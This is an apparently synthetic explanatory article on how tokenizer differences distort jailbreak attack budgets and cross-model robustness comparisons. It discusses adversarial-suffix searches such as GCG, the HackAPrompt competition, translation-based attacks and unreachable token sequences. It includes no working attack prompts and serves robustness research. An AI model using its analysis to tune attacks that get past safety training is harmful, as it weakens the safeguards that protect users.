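# How tokenizers affect attack budgets and robustness comparisons between language models

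## What an attack budget is and where the tokenizer enters

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train most public models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or hacking. Researchers test how firmly a model refuses by writing inputs meant to make it answer anyway, or searching for them by computer, and counting how often they work. These are called adversarial inputs, and one that gets past a model's safety training is called a jailbreak. Such a test usually has an attack budget, which is a limit on how far the attacker may change the input or how much effort may go into finding the change.

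Many attack budgets are measured in tokens, the units of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. A tokenizer is the fixed procedure that splits text into tokens for a given model. Model families use different tokenizers, so a budget of 20 tokens allows different amounts of text for different models. A table that ranks models by how well they withstand 20-token attacks may therefore partly reflect differences between their tokenizers.

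### Threat models and success rates

An attack budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fairly complete threat model for a chat assistant. The attacker sends one message and reads one reply. They may inspect the model's internal workings, but may not remove the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) or write the opening of the model's reply. The message must also pass a filter, which acts as a budget on the input by rejecting text with too many rare combinations of tokens.

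In practice, an attack counts as successful if a judge, often another language model, compares the request with the reply and decides that the reply is harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which the attack obtains a reply judged harmful. Boreiko and colleagues concede that no existing judge is perfect.

An attack success rate (ASR) means little without its budget, because the same model can have different rates under different budgets. The strongest attack that Boreiko and colleagues ran succeeded on 82 percent of requests to Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 with no filter in place, and on 63 percent after they turned the filter on and adapted the attack to pass it.

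### Why images have a common budget and text does not

Research on image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, settled on a common budget early. An image *x* is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. The attacker may submit an altered image *x′* as long as

‖*x′* − *x*‖ₚ ≤ *r*

where the bars measure the size of the change and *r* is the limit. With *p* = ∞, no single number may move by more than *r*. If the numbers run from 0 to 255 and *r* is 8, every pixel may become slightly lighter or darker, and a person will hardly notice. With *p* = 2, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so a large change in one place uses up what could have been many small ones. Boreiko and colleagues credit this shared budget with much of the field's progress, though they add that it held back work on threat models that start from the properties of an input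 and not from its distance to an original.

The pixel bound is defined only in terms of the image. Two classifiers that take the same image format receive the same numbers, so *r* = 8 permits the same altered pictures against both.

Text has no obvious equivalent. Changing one letter turns "now" into "not", and many attacks aren't designed to go unnoticed. Some append a visibly meaningless string, called an adversarial suffix, to the request, while others rewrite the request in fluent, persuasive prose. Boreiko and colleagues found that papers on such attacks report the ASR alongside different combinations of fluency, number of queries, running time and length, which makes results hard to compare across papers. Researchers who agree to measure length must also choose a unit, and tokens are the natural choice for a search that works by swapping tokens.

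### How a byte-pair tokenizer works

Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, many Cyrillic and Arabic letters take two, Chinese and Devanagari characters take three, and many emoji take four (Kim and Jung, 2026, *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*). A few models read bytes directly, but this makes their input sequences long. Most tokenizers therefore compress the bytes into shorter sequences, most commonly with byte-pair encoding (BPE).

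To build a BPE tokenizer, a developer starts with a vocabulary of single bytes and a large sample of text. A program counts how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in the sample, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replaces every occurrence of the pair with that token. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size *V* that the developer chose, and it records the merges in order. To tokenize a new text, the program splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the same order.

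A good deal hangs on that order. Suppose the sample consists of the words *the* (5 times), *this* (3), *hat* (4) and *rat* (3). The most frequent pair is t+h, with 8 occurrences, so *th* becomes the first merge. Then come a+t (7), th+e (5) and h+at (4). Stop there and call the result Tokenizer A. Now let the sample contain *hat* 9 times instead of 4. This time a+t comes first (12), followed by h+at (9), t+h (8) and th+e (5). Call this Tokenizer B. The two have the same vocabulary of eleven tokens, seven letters and four merges, and they still cut words differently:

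| Word | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| hath | h · a · th (3 tokens) | hat · h (2 tokens) |
| rather | r · a · the · r (4 tokens) | r · at · h · e · r (5 tokens) |

Real tokenizers behave in the same way. *LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *Rathaus*, German for "city hall", a compound of *Rat* and *haus*. A BPE tokenizer trained mostly on English merges t+h early, which rules out the split into *Rat* and *haus* even when both are in the vocabulary. As with most texts, the vocabulary allows several token sequences for this word, and the one the tokenizer assigns is called the canonical tokenization.

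Developers also fix some token boundaries by hand before any merging starts. Most tokenizers first split text at spaces, so "New York" can never become a single token (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2026). Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts runs of digits into groups of up to three, so 1337 becomes two tokens, 133 and 7. The tokenizers of Microsoft's Phi-3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 2 give every digit its own token, so 1337 becomes four tokens.

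### Vocabulary sizes and bytes per token

*How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) tests a range of tokenizers on a harmless sentence from Isaiah Berlin's essay on Tolstoy: "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing." The sentence has 60 characters and, because they are all plain English text, 60 bytes. It would be 14 tokens if each word and punctuation mark were one token.

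| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Tokens in the sentence | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 18 | 3.33 |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | 15 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o | 200,019 | 16 | 3.75 |

GPT-4o's tokenizer has over 70,000 more tokens to draw on than Llama 3's, and here it needs one more.

Vocabularies have grown considerably since Llama 2. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists 200,019 tokens for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Meister and colleagues list 262,144 for Google's Gemma 3, and Kim and Jung counted 248,044 in the tokenizer files of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. Published sizes sometimes include padding or differ between sources. A figure of 151,936 for Qwen 2.5 includes unused rows that pad out the model's token table; the tokenizer itself has 151,665 entries. For OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Upstage gives 50,280 and Meister and colleagues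 give 100,278, a difference too large for padding to explain.

For a budget, the more useful quantity is bytes per token, the average amount of text that one token covers. Altıntaş and colleagues measured it as a by-product of training fourteen models that were identical except for their tokenizers. Each model read about 100 billion tokens from the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Those tokens amounted to 100 gigabytes of text for the model that reads raw bytes, 287 with Phi-3's tokenizer, 452 with Llama 3.2's, 467 with GPT-4o's and 471 with Gemma 2's. Phi-3's tokenizer therefore averaged roughly 2.9 bytes per token and Gemma 2's roughly 4.7, so the same number of tokens covered 64 percent more text with Gemma 2's tokenizer.

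Much of this gap seems to come from languages other than English. Phi-3's tokenizer derives from Llama 2's. In *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026) matched 45 billion Llama 2 tokens with 188 billion bytes of largely English training text, or about 4.2 bytes per token. Kim and Jung saw the same pattern among six newer tokenizers, with vocabularies from about 100,000 to 248,000. On a standard set of translated sentences, the six tokenizers' English token counts were within 4 percent of one another, but their totals over all 204 languages ranged from 11.6 million to 18.6 million tokens.

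It would be convenient if vocabulary size predicted bytes per token. It does so only loosely, because developers fill their vocabularies with different things:

- The first LLaMA and Mistral 7B both have 32,000 tokens. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) reports 30.5 and 29.3 tokens per English sentence for them, but on Telugu, a language of southern India, Mistral needs 34.9 percent fewer tokens than LLaMA.
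- Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, built tokenizers with exactly GPT-4o's vocabulary size. One that respects spaces needs 9 percent more tokens than GPT-4o's on English. One that may merge across spaces, so that "of the" can be a single token, needs 6 percent fewer, though it needs 29 percent more on the database language SQL.
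- Upstage's own tokenizer is slightly smaller than that of gpt-oss, at 196,608 tokens, and covers 4.69 bytes per token on Korean chat replies where gpt-oss covers 3.45.

The 4 percent that Kim and Jung found for English is also a favourable case. Roberts and colleagues compared ten tokenizers, including those of Claude, Gemini and Grok, on eight kinds of text. They measured characters per token, which for plain English text is the same as bytes per token. The highest and lowest values differed by about 20 to 50 percent on most kinds of text, and by 100 percent on emoji and on digits. Averages from ordinary prose also may not apply to attacks, because many adversarial suffixes look much more like scrambled text than like prose. When Roberts and colleagues replaced the characters of an essay at random, characters per token fell exponentially as the replacements accumulated.

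### The problem stated formally

Let *x* be a test request and *x′* a text that the attacker might send in its place. A budget consists of a cost *c* and a limit *B*. The cost may depend on the model *M* under attack, so write it *c*_M(*x*, *x′*). The budget then picks out a set of allowed texts:

*A*_M(*x*, *B*) = { *x′* : *c*_M(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *B* }

The ASR at budget *B* is the share of requests *x* for which the attack finds a text in *A*_M(*x*, *B*) that draws a harmful response from *M*. A comparison of two models *M* and *N* at the same nominal *B* is even when *A*_M(*x*, *B*) = *A*_N(*x*, *B*) for every request, and uneven otherwise.

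Under the pixel bound, an attack uses the same amount of the budget against every model, so every comparison is even. When the budget limits the length of a suffix *s* in tokens, the amount used is |*h*_M(*s*)|, the number of tokens that *h*_M, the tokenizer of model *M*, produces from *s*. Suppose the budget *B* is 15 tokens and the attacker wants to append Berlin's sentence about the fox. The same sentence is within the budget against Llama 3 but exceeds it against GPT-4o and Llama 2.

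An exchange rate, say 18 tokens for Llama 2 wherever Llama 3 gets 15, can equalise the average amount of text. That may be good enough for some purposes, but it will not make the sets of admitted strings equal. With the toy tokenizers, no single rate works for both *hath* and *rather*, because Tokenizer A needs a higher limit than Tokenizer B to admit *hath* (3 against 2) but a lower one to admit *rather* (4 against 5).

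An uneven comparison is not necessarily misleading, because the definition concerns only what the attacker may send. If the extra texts allowed against one model contain no working attack, that model's ASR does not change. How much unevenness affects the results has to be measured.

### Kinds of budget

The sets above describe budgets on the input, which include limits on added tokens, perplexity and edit distance. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, per token. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original text into the altered one. The tokenizer can affect all of these budgets because each can use the token as its unit.

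Effort budgets limit the search for an attack by capping the number of queries the attacker sends to the model or the amount of computation, but they don't restrict what the search can find. Boreiko and colleagues report computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), elementary calculations whose number does not depend on the hardware. The tokenizer still affects this number because a model does more computation on a text that its tokenizer splits into more pieces.

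There are two ways to measure an attack budget independently of the target model. A shared-reference budget measures every text with one fixed tokenizer or model, whichever model is under attack. For example, the filter that Boreiko and colleagues use runs on Llama 2's tokenizer even when the target is a Gemma model. A tokenizer-free budget counts characters, bytes or some other quantity that needs no tokenizer. Roberts and colleagues apply both ideas to the advertised limits on how much text a model can take in at once, converting them into characters and into equivalent Llama 3 tokens. They note that the choice of Llama 3 is arbitrary.

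Either kind of input budget makes a comparison even in the sense defined above, but the shared reference favors text that its own tokenizer encodes in fewer tokens. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* reports that the first LLaMA's tokenizer has so few Telugu entries that 90 percent of the tokens it produces for Telugu are single bytes. A limit of 20 tokens counted with that tokenizer allows at most about 20 characters of Telugu, compared with about 80 characters of English.

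An attack budget measured without a tokenizer still depends on the choice of unit. Roberts and colleagues count characters as Unicode code points, the numbered entries in the international character standard, because byte counts depend on the encoding and counts of visible characters can change with the version of the standard. Limits of 60 bytes and 60 characters are equivalent for Berlin's sentence, but for a Hindi translation the byte limit is nearly three times as strict, because each Devanagari character takes three bytes.

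## Limits on the number of tokens

The simplest input budget caps the number of tokens an attacker may add to a request. A common cap for adversarial suffixes is 20 tokens. The range of text an attacker can add under such a cap depends on both the tokenizer's vocabulary size and the number of bytes per token.

### What 20 tokens allow

With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, an attacker can fill each of *L* positions in *V* ways, so there are *V*^*L* sequences of length *L*. Logarithms make such numbers easier to handle. A choice among 2^*k* options is worth *k* bits, so a limit of *L* tokens gives the attacker *L* · log₂(*V*) bits of choice. For *L* = 20:

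| Vocabulary size | Example | Bits per token | Bits in 20 tokens | Sequences of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | Llama 2 | 14.97 | 299 | 1.3 × 10^90 |
| 128,256 | Llama 3 | 16.97 | 339 | 1.5 × 10^102 |
| 256,128 | Gemma 2 | 17.97 | 359 | 1.5 × 10^108 |

A 20-token limit gives the attacker 40 more bits against Llama 3 than against Llama 2, or about a trillion times as many sequences. To match Llama 2's 299 bits, the limit would have to fall to 17.6 tokens for Llama 3 and 16.7 for Gemma 2. Allowing shorter suffixes hardly changes the totals, since there are only 1/*V* as many 19-token sequences as 20-token ones, where *V* is the vocabulary size.

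These figures are upper bounds on the number of distinct texts, because they include non-canonical sequences, which the tokenizer never produces. The toy Tokenizer A has 11 tokens and therefore 121 two-token sequences, but no typed text produces nine of them. One is *hat · h*, because Tokenizer A cuts *hath* into *h · a · th*. That leaves 112 texts that are exactly two tokens long. Real vocabularies also contain special markers and fragments of characters, which reduce the number further.

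The same token limit can be larger in bytes against one model and larger in bits against another. At the rates for Berlin's sentence about the fox, 20 tokens hold 80 bytes against Llama 3 and 75 against GPT-4o, so the attacker can write slightly more against Llama 3. But the same limit is 352 bits against GPT-4o and 339 against Llama 3, because GPT-4o has a larger vocabulary. Both units are useful, since bits are the natural unit for the size of a search and bytes for the amount a person could write.

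Adversarial suffixes can also reverse the pattern found in prose. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) lists a set of suffixes that average 20.2 tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer, 21.0 with Gemini Pro's, 22.2 with Llama 3's, 22.3 with Qwen's and 27.0 with that of Baichuan2, a Chinese model. The gaps are smaller in a second set, which averages 20.0 tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer and 23.9 with Baichuan2's.

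Llama 3's tokenizer uses 10 percent more tokens than Llama 2's for the first set of suffixes, but 17 percent fewer for the fox sentence. Adjusting the limit by a ratio measured on ordinary English would therefore have moved it in the wrong direction. Vocabulary size doesn't reliably predict token counts either. Baichuan2's tokenizer has a vocabulary nearly four times as large as Llama 2's, yet it splits these suffixes into a third more tokens.

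### Attack strength and suffix length

Any attack allowed under a 25-token limit is also allowed under a 60-token limit, so the best attack within 60 tokens must be at least as good as the best within 25. But a test measures only the best attack found, and longer suffixes can be harder to search. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) compared suffix lengths against Google's Gemma-7B, limiting each search to 1,000 steps. Success was highest at about 25 tokens and clearly lowest at 60. The ASR measured at a given length therefore also depends on how hard the attacker searched.

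An early attempt to relate strength to length used bits. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, worked with small models, of 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attacker controlled the first *a* tokens of the input and tried to force the model to continue with an exact sequence of *t* random tokens. In the main experiments the attacker didn't change the tokens themselves but altered their activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes from them. The longest sequence that the attacker could force half the time grew in proportion to the number of tokens under control:

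*t*_max = *κa*

The multiplier *κ* ranged from 24 to 128 across the models. Fort then converted both sides to bits. If each token's activation consists of *d* numbers with *p* bits each, the attacker controls *dp* bits per token. Each output token takes log₂(*V*) bits to specify. The number of input bits needed for each output bit, which Fort calls the attack resistance, is then

*χ* = *dp* / (*κ* log₂ *V*)

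For the smallest Pythia model, *d* is 512, *p* is 16, *κ* is 24.2 and *V* is 50,304, so *χ* is about 22. Across the five Pythia models, *χ* was between 15 and 25, and for Microsoft's Phi-1 it was 49.

On the smallest Pythia model, Fort also tried replacing input tokens, which is closer to what a suffix does. It took 11.7 input tokens to force one output token, 16.7 to force two and 33.4 to force four. The weighted average was about eight input tokens per output token. The log₂(*V*) factors for input and output cancel, so the attack resistance is also about eight.

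Under the formula, *κ* for activations should fall by 13 percent if the vocabulary grows from 50,304 to 256,128 tokens while *χ*, *d* and *p* stay the same, because each output token takes more bits to specify. For token replacement, the vocabulary size cancels, so the ratio should stay at eight to one. Fort's experiments can't test either prediction, because all the models had vocabularies of between 50,120 and 50,304 tokens.

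Even if every model required the same ratio of attack tokens to output tokens, the number of attack tokens needed for a given text would depend on the tokenizer. At eight attack tokens per output token, making a model produce the fox sentence would take 120 attack tokens against Llama 3, which splits the sentence into 15 tokens, and 144 against Llama 2, which splits it into 18. With a limit of 130 attack tokens, the attack would succeed only against Llama 3, so Llama 2 would look safer even though both models resist equally well.

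The eight-to-one ratio may also not hold for ordinary language. Fort's targets were random tokens, which are hard for a model to predict, whereas much of a fluent sentence is predictable from its beginning. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) found that attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo usually succeeded until the target string was close to the length of the attack prompt, which is a ratio closer to one to one. The two studies also used different models and attacks, so predictability may explain only part of the gap.

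*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) found broad support for attack length growing in proportion to target length, and some indication that it has to grow faster. One of its attacks used 256 tokens to obtain a particular 15-digit number. That is about 17 attack tokens per output token if the tokenizer gives each digit its own token, but about 51 for the same number if it groups digits in threes, as GPT-4's does.

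### Training against short suffixes

Longer suffixes also slow adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks on a model and train it to refuse them. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, needed 13.8 hours to train the model Vicuna-7B on 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours on 50-token ones. They argue that to resist suffixes of length *L*, it should be enough to train on suffixes whose length grows only as √*L*.

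They derive this rule for a much simpler system, a one-layer linear transformer that learns a regression task from examples in its input. The attacker adds corrupted examples at the end. If the system trains with *L*_train corrupted examples and faces *L*_test of them later, the upper bound on its error depends on the ratio

√*L*_test / *L*_train

Fu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in five chat models with about seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each model on suffixes of six lengths, from 5 to 50 tokens, and tested it on eight lengths, from 5 to 120, which gave 48 combinations for each model and attack method. When training and testing used the same attack method, the correlation between the ratio and the ASR exceeded 0.7 for every model. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the ASR of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30 percent in every experiment.

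The pattern was inconsistent across other attack methods. For Llama 3, none of the four other suffix attacks showed a significant correlation. Fu and colleagues point out that training had reduced the success of two of these methods to nearly zero on most models, which leaves too little variation to show a correlation. This is a reasonable explanation for those two methods, but it also means that their results provide little evidence for or against the square-root rule.

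The five models don't share a tokenizer, and the experiments fix suffix lengths in tokens. Suppose that a second tokenizer cuts every suffix into *c* times as many tokens as the first. The ratio for the same texts becomes

√(*cL*_test) / (*cL*_train) = (1/√*c*) · √*L*_test / *L*_train

Within one model, every ratio shrinks by the same factor and the correlation doesn't change, so the five separate results are unaffected. But a safe value of the ratio found on one model would not apply to another. Baichuan2 needs 1.34 times as many tokens as Llama 2 for the first set of suffixes from Nurlanov and colleagues, so its ratio would be 14 percent lower for the same training and test texts.

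The full bound is less sensitive to the unit than the short form of the rule. Its term for suffix length is proportional to

*n*² · *L*_test² / *L*_train⁴

where *n* is the length of the original prompt. If a new tokenizer multiplies all three lengths by *c*, the factors cancel. The dependence on the unit appears once *n* drops out of the rule, which is harmless as long as the prompts and the tokenizer stay fixed. Unfortunately, real tokenizers don't stretch prompts and suffixes equally. Llama 3's tokenizer shortens ordinary English relative to Llama 2's and lengthens the suffixes above, so the cancellation would be incomplete.

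### Scoring a competition by prompt length

An attack budget can also penalize token use instead of capping it. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 adversarial prompts. Each of the ten challenges asked for a prompt that made a model output a set phrase or a hidden key. Competitors could choose among GPT-3, ChatGPT and Google's Flan-T5-XXL for each challenge. The organizers wanted to reward short prompts.

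A successful prompt of |*p*| tokens earned

*D* · (10,000 − |*p*|)

points, where *D* was the difficulty of the challenge, from 1 to 10. The organizers doubled the score for prompts that worked on ChatGPT, which had proved harder to fool in their early tests. (They print the constant as 10⁵, but their worked example and the leaderboard use 10,000.) A 500-token prompt that beat ChatGPT on a challenge of difficulty 3 was therefore worth 2 · 3 · 9,500 = 57,000 points.

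The length penalty was small for most prompts. Using 500 tokens lowered the score by 5 percent, while the choice of model could double it. Length mattered much more on the ninth challenge, where an early leading entry used 5,019 tokens and scored 89,658 points. The winning team eventually shortened its answer to 227 tokens, which scored 175,914 points by the same formula. Among teams that had solved the same challenges, a single token could decide the ranking.

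Schulhoff and colleagues don't say which tokenizer they used to count tokens. If they computed |*p*| with each model's own tokenizer, the same prompt could earn different scores against GPT-3 and Flan-T5 even if it worked on both. The difference would usually be tiny. Six extra tokens on a short prompt lower the score by about 0.06 percent, which is negligible for measuring robustness but enough to separate two near-perfect entries.

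Counting tokens with the same reference tokenizer for every model would remove this problem. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, measures all its prompt lengths with OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer. But a shared count can't make a text usable by every model. The tenth challenge accepted only emoji, and the organizers barred Flan-T5 because its tokenizer couldn't handle them. Nobody solved that challenge with either of the other two models.

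### The same sentence in other languages

In 2023 Petrov and colleagues found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as English for the same content. Much of the early interest was in cost, since providers charge by the token. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), for instance, extended earlier work on the cost of Japanese to 21 more languages.

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) updated the measurement for seven current tokenizers, using 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations. The table gives the number of tokens in each translation divided by the number in the English original, for the six openly available tokenizers.

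| Language | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Qwen 3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

These six tokenizers all need between 52,000 and 54,000 tokens for the English text, so the columns are roughly comparable. A limit of 20 tokens allows about 3.4 times as much Hindi against Gemma 3 as against Qwen 3. Mistral's tokenizer fits more French into a limit than DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's fits nearly 50% more Chinese. A rate for converting token limits between two models would therefore have to depend on the language of the attack, which the attacker can choose.

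A token limit can allow different amounts of text even in English. The seventh tokenizer, which Anthropic uses for its fifth-generation Claude models, needs about 84,000 tokens for the same English text. A 20-token limit allows an attacker roughly 37 percent less English against these models than against models that use the other six tokenizers. Anthropic doesn't publish the tokenizer, so Serval obtained the counts from the company's token-counting service, whose results Anthropic describes as estimates.

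A limit in bits would miss much of this variation. Serval trained several tokenizers with exactly 50,000 tokens each, on the same total amount of text but with different proportions of French and English. With no French in the training data, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. With 25 percent French, it needed 1.17 times as many. Twenty tokens equal 312 bits with either tokenizer, but the amount of French that fits in them differs widely.

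A character limit would still be somewhat stricter for French, because the French translations had 18 percent more characters than the English originals.

News articles are also only one kind of text. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) examines programming help separately because technical vocabulary often behaves differently from conversational language. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for comparing tokenizers across 31 languages, includes a warning that its fairness scores measure only tokenization efficiency, not differences in what models can do in each language.

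Translation alone can use up a token budget. The test questions in *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of jailbreak methods, average 14.78 tokens as written and 38.06 in the version that uses Zulu. If a budget allowed a prompt to grow by at most 20 tokens, the average Zulu question would exceed it.

### Limits on the length of the reply

Tests of robustness usually cap the length of the model's reply as well, and the judge sees only what the model produced before the cap. A reply that begins with a refusal and then complies may count as harmless or harmful depending on where the cap falls. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), a widely used benchmark for attacks and defenses, reports that changing the cap could change the ASR by up to 30 percent under an older judging method that searched replies for particular strings. Earlier papers had used different caps, and *HarmBench* concludes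 that comparisons between them were close to meaningless. It fixes the cap at 512 tokens and introduces judges less sensitive to it.

More recent results suggest that the exact token limit matters little in English. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested limits from 256 to 4,096 tokens on 15 models. The ASR varied little and was highest at 2,048 tokens, the limit the paper used for its other experiments. At the rates for the fox sentence, 512 tokens come to about 1,700 bytes for Llama 2 and 2,050 for Llama 3. If a sixteenfold change in the limit makes little difference, this 20 percent gap is unlikely to distort a comparison.

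That reassurance may not extend to languages that need many more tokens. At Serval's rates, 512 tokens of Khmer with Gemma 3's tokenizer hold as much content as 211 tokens of English, or about eight news sentences. With Mistral's tokenizer, they hold as much as 36 tokens of English, so a judge would receive little more than one sentence of the reply.

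## Token sequences that no text produces, and texts with many token sequences

A 20-token limit allows 1.3 × 10^90 sequences against Llama 2, including some that no typed text produces. Many token sequences can also spell the same text, but the tokenizer uses only one of them. Both facts matter for attack budgets because many attacks search directly over token IDs, the numbers a model takes as input, while most services accept only text.

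### The round-trip check

A token sequence is reachable if the tokenizer produces it from some text. To test a sequence *v*, a program decodes it into text, encodes that text again and compares the result with *v*. In the notation used above, with dec for decoding, *v* is reachable if and only if

*h*_M(dec(*v*)) = *v*

One test is enough because a token sequence spells only one text. If that text doesn't lead back to *v*, no other text will.

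Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, give some harmless examples from the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model:

| Token sequence | Text | What the tokenizer produces |
|---|---|---|
| th · e | the | the |
| tha · n · ks | thanks | thanks |
| Th · ing | Thing | T · hing |
| Th · inging | Thinging | T · hing · ing |

The last sequence grows from two tokens to three. A suffix that fits within a 20-token limit during the search can therefore exceed the limit once somebody types it.

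Even a single token can be unreachable, meaning that no text produces it. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found more than 200 unreachable tokens in the tokenizer of an early OLMo model, all of them combinations of spaces and line breaks. The tokenizers of Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral include a token for every byte value as well as ordinary tokens for letters and digits, so text never produces many of the byte tokens. Such tokens hardly change the size of an attack budget. Removing 200 of OLMo's 50,280 tokens reduces the budget for a 20-token suffix by about 0.1 bits.

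A token may hold only part of a character, such as three of an emoji's four bytes. That token doesn't decode to valid text by itself, but a longer sequence containing it may, so Land and Bartolo leave such tokens out of their count. Vieira and colleagues run the round trip on bytes, partly because popular software libraries hide decoding errors. For an attacker who can only type, the complete sequence must also decode to valid text.

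### Merges at the borders of a suffix

In a conversation, a suffix sits between the request and the chat template, which is the text and markers that the provider's software puts around each message. Several attack tools, including HarmBench, decode and re-encode the suffix by itself, which can let through a token sequence that the tokenizer never produces in context.

Suppose the request is *rat* and the suffix is *hat*. Toy tokenizer A splits the request into *r · at* and keeps the suffix as one token, so each passes the check separately. Joined, they make *rathat*, where a *t* is next to an *h*. Tokenizer A merges t+h before anything else, so it splits *rathat* into *r · a · th · at*, and no text produces the sequence *r · at · hat*.

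Tokenizer B has the same eleven tokens but merges a+t first, so it produces *r · at · hat*. An attacker who can only enter text could use an attack that relies on this sequence against the model with tokenizer B, but not against the other model.

Vieira and colleagues proved that a sequence of BPE tokens is reachable if and only if every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is reachable. This holds because re-encoding can depart from the sequence only if some merge crosses the boundary between two tokens, and the first such merge involves only pieces of those two tokens. A 20-token suffix in the middle of a conversation contains 19 pairs and forms two more with the tokens just before and after it. Checking the suffix separately misses those two.

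The theorem assumes that each token passes the check individually, and it covers only merging. Real tokenizers also have hand-written splitting rules, which can behave oddly. GPT-2's rules normally keep an apostrophe with the *s* after it, but in "Inc.'s" they attach the apostrophe to the full stop. The safest check is therefore to run the model's actual tokenizer on the whole conversation.

Border merges also make the length of a suffix ambiguous. With Tokenizer A, *hat* is one token by itself, but adding it to *rat* raises the total from two tokens to four. Adding *e* to *th* leaves the total at one. Researchers who set a token limit should state whether it applies to the suffix encoded separately or to the growth of the whole input. The two counts will usually be close for a long suffix, since only the tokens at its ends differ.

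### How often attacks produce unreachable sequences

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a robustness-testing toolkit that checks whether text can produce the token sequence of the whole conversation. The test data were 750,000 candidate inputs from 3,000 runs of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used attack that searches for a suffix by swapping tokens. The whole-conversation check rejected 56.4 percent of the candidates as unreachable, while nanoGCG, an existing implementation, rejected 54.7 percent.

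The difference, which *AdversariaLLM* rounds to 2 percent, is about 13,000 candidates. They affected 94 percent of the runs. In some cases, up to 15 percent of the candidates that passed the older filters were unreachable.

Small failure rates for pairs of tokens add up over a long suffix, which may help explain why more than half of all candidates fail either check. Vieira and colleagues note that nearly all of the roughly 2.5 billion possible token pairs in GPT-2's tokenizer are reachable. But if each adjacent pair had an independent 4 percent chance of failing, 54 percent of 20-token sequences would contain at least one bad pair. GCG's candidates aren't random sequences, so this calculation only illustrates the effect.

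Rejecting half the sequences barely reduces the attacker's budget in bits. If only 43.6 percent of the 20-token sequences for Llama 2 were reachable, the attacker would lose 1.2 of 299 bits. The upper bounds given earlier for the size of a token budget are therefore accurate enough, but unreachable sequences can still invalidate individual test results.

Token sequences that no text produces can bias the attack success rate (ASR) in either direction. A tester who feeds token IDs directly to the model may count a success that no user of a text service could reproduce. If the tester instead converts the sequence to text and sends that, the model receives a different sequence from the one the search selected, and an attack that worked during the search may fail.

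*AdversariaLLM* reports that its tokenization corrections together raised GCG's ASR by up to 28 percent on some models, with the same model weights, requests and attack algorithm. The corrections fixed misaligned whitespace and faulty end-of-turn markers as well as adding the stricter reachability check, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from that check. The combined figure is the relevant one for comparing results across papers, because two papers could report noticeably different success rates for the same attack on the same model if their software handles tokens differently.

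### One text, many token sequences

Llama 3's tokenizer splits *penguin* into *p · enguin*, but its vocabulary also allows *peng · uin*, which decodes to the same word. The tokenizer always chooses the first split, called the canonical one, so entering text never produces the second.

Counting the possibilities is easy. Let *n*_j be the number of ways to cut the first *j* characters of a text, with *n*_0 = 1. Every token that ends at position *j* starts after some earlier position *i*, and

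*n*_j = sum of *n*_i over all tokens that cover characters *i* + 1 to *j*

With the vocabulary that the toy tokenizers share, the prefixes *h*, *ha*, *hat* and *hath* have 1, 1, 3 and 4 tokenizations, respectively. The four tokenizations of *hath* are *h · a · t · h*, *h · a · th*, *h · at · h* and *hat · h*.

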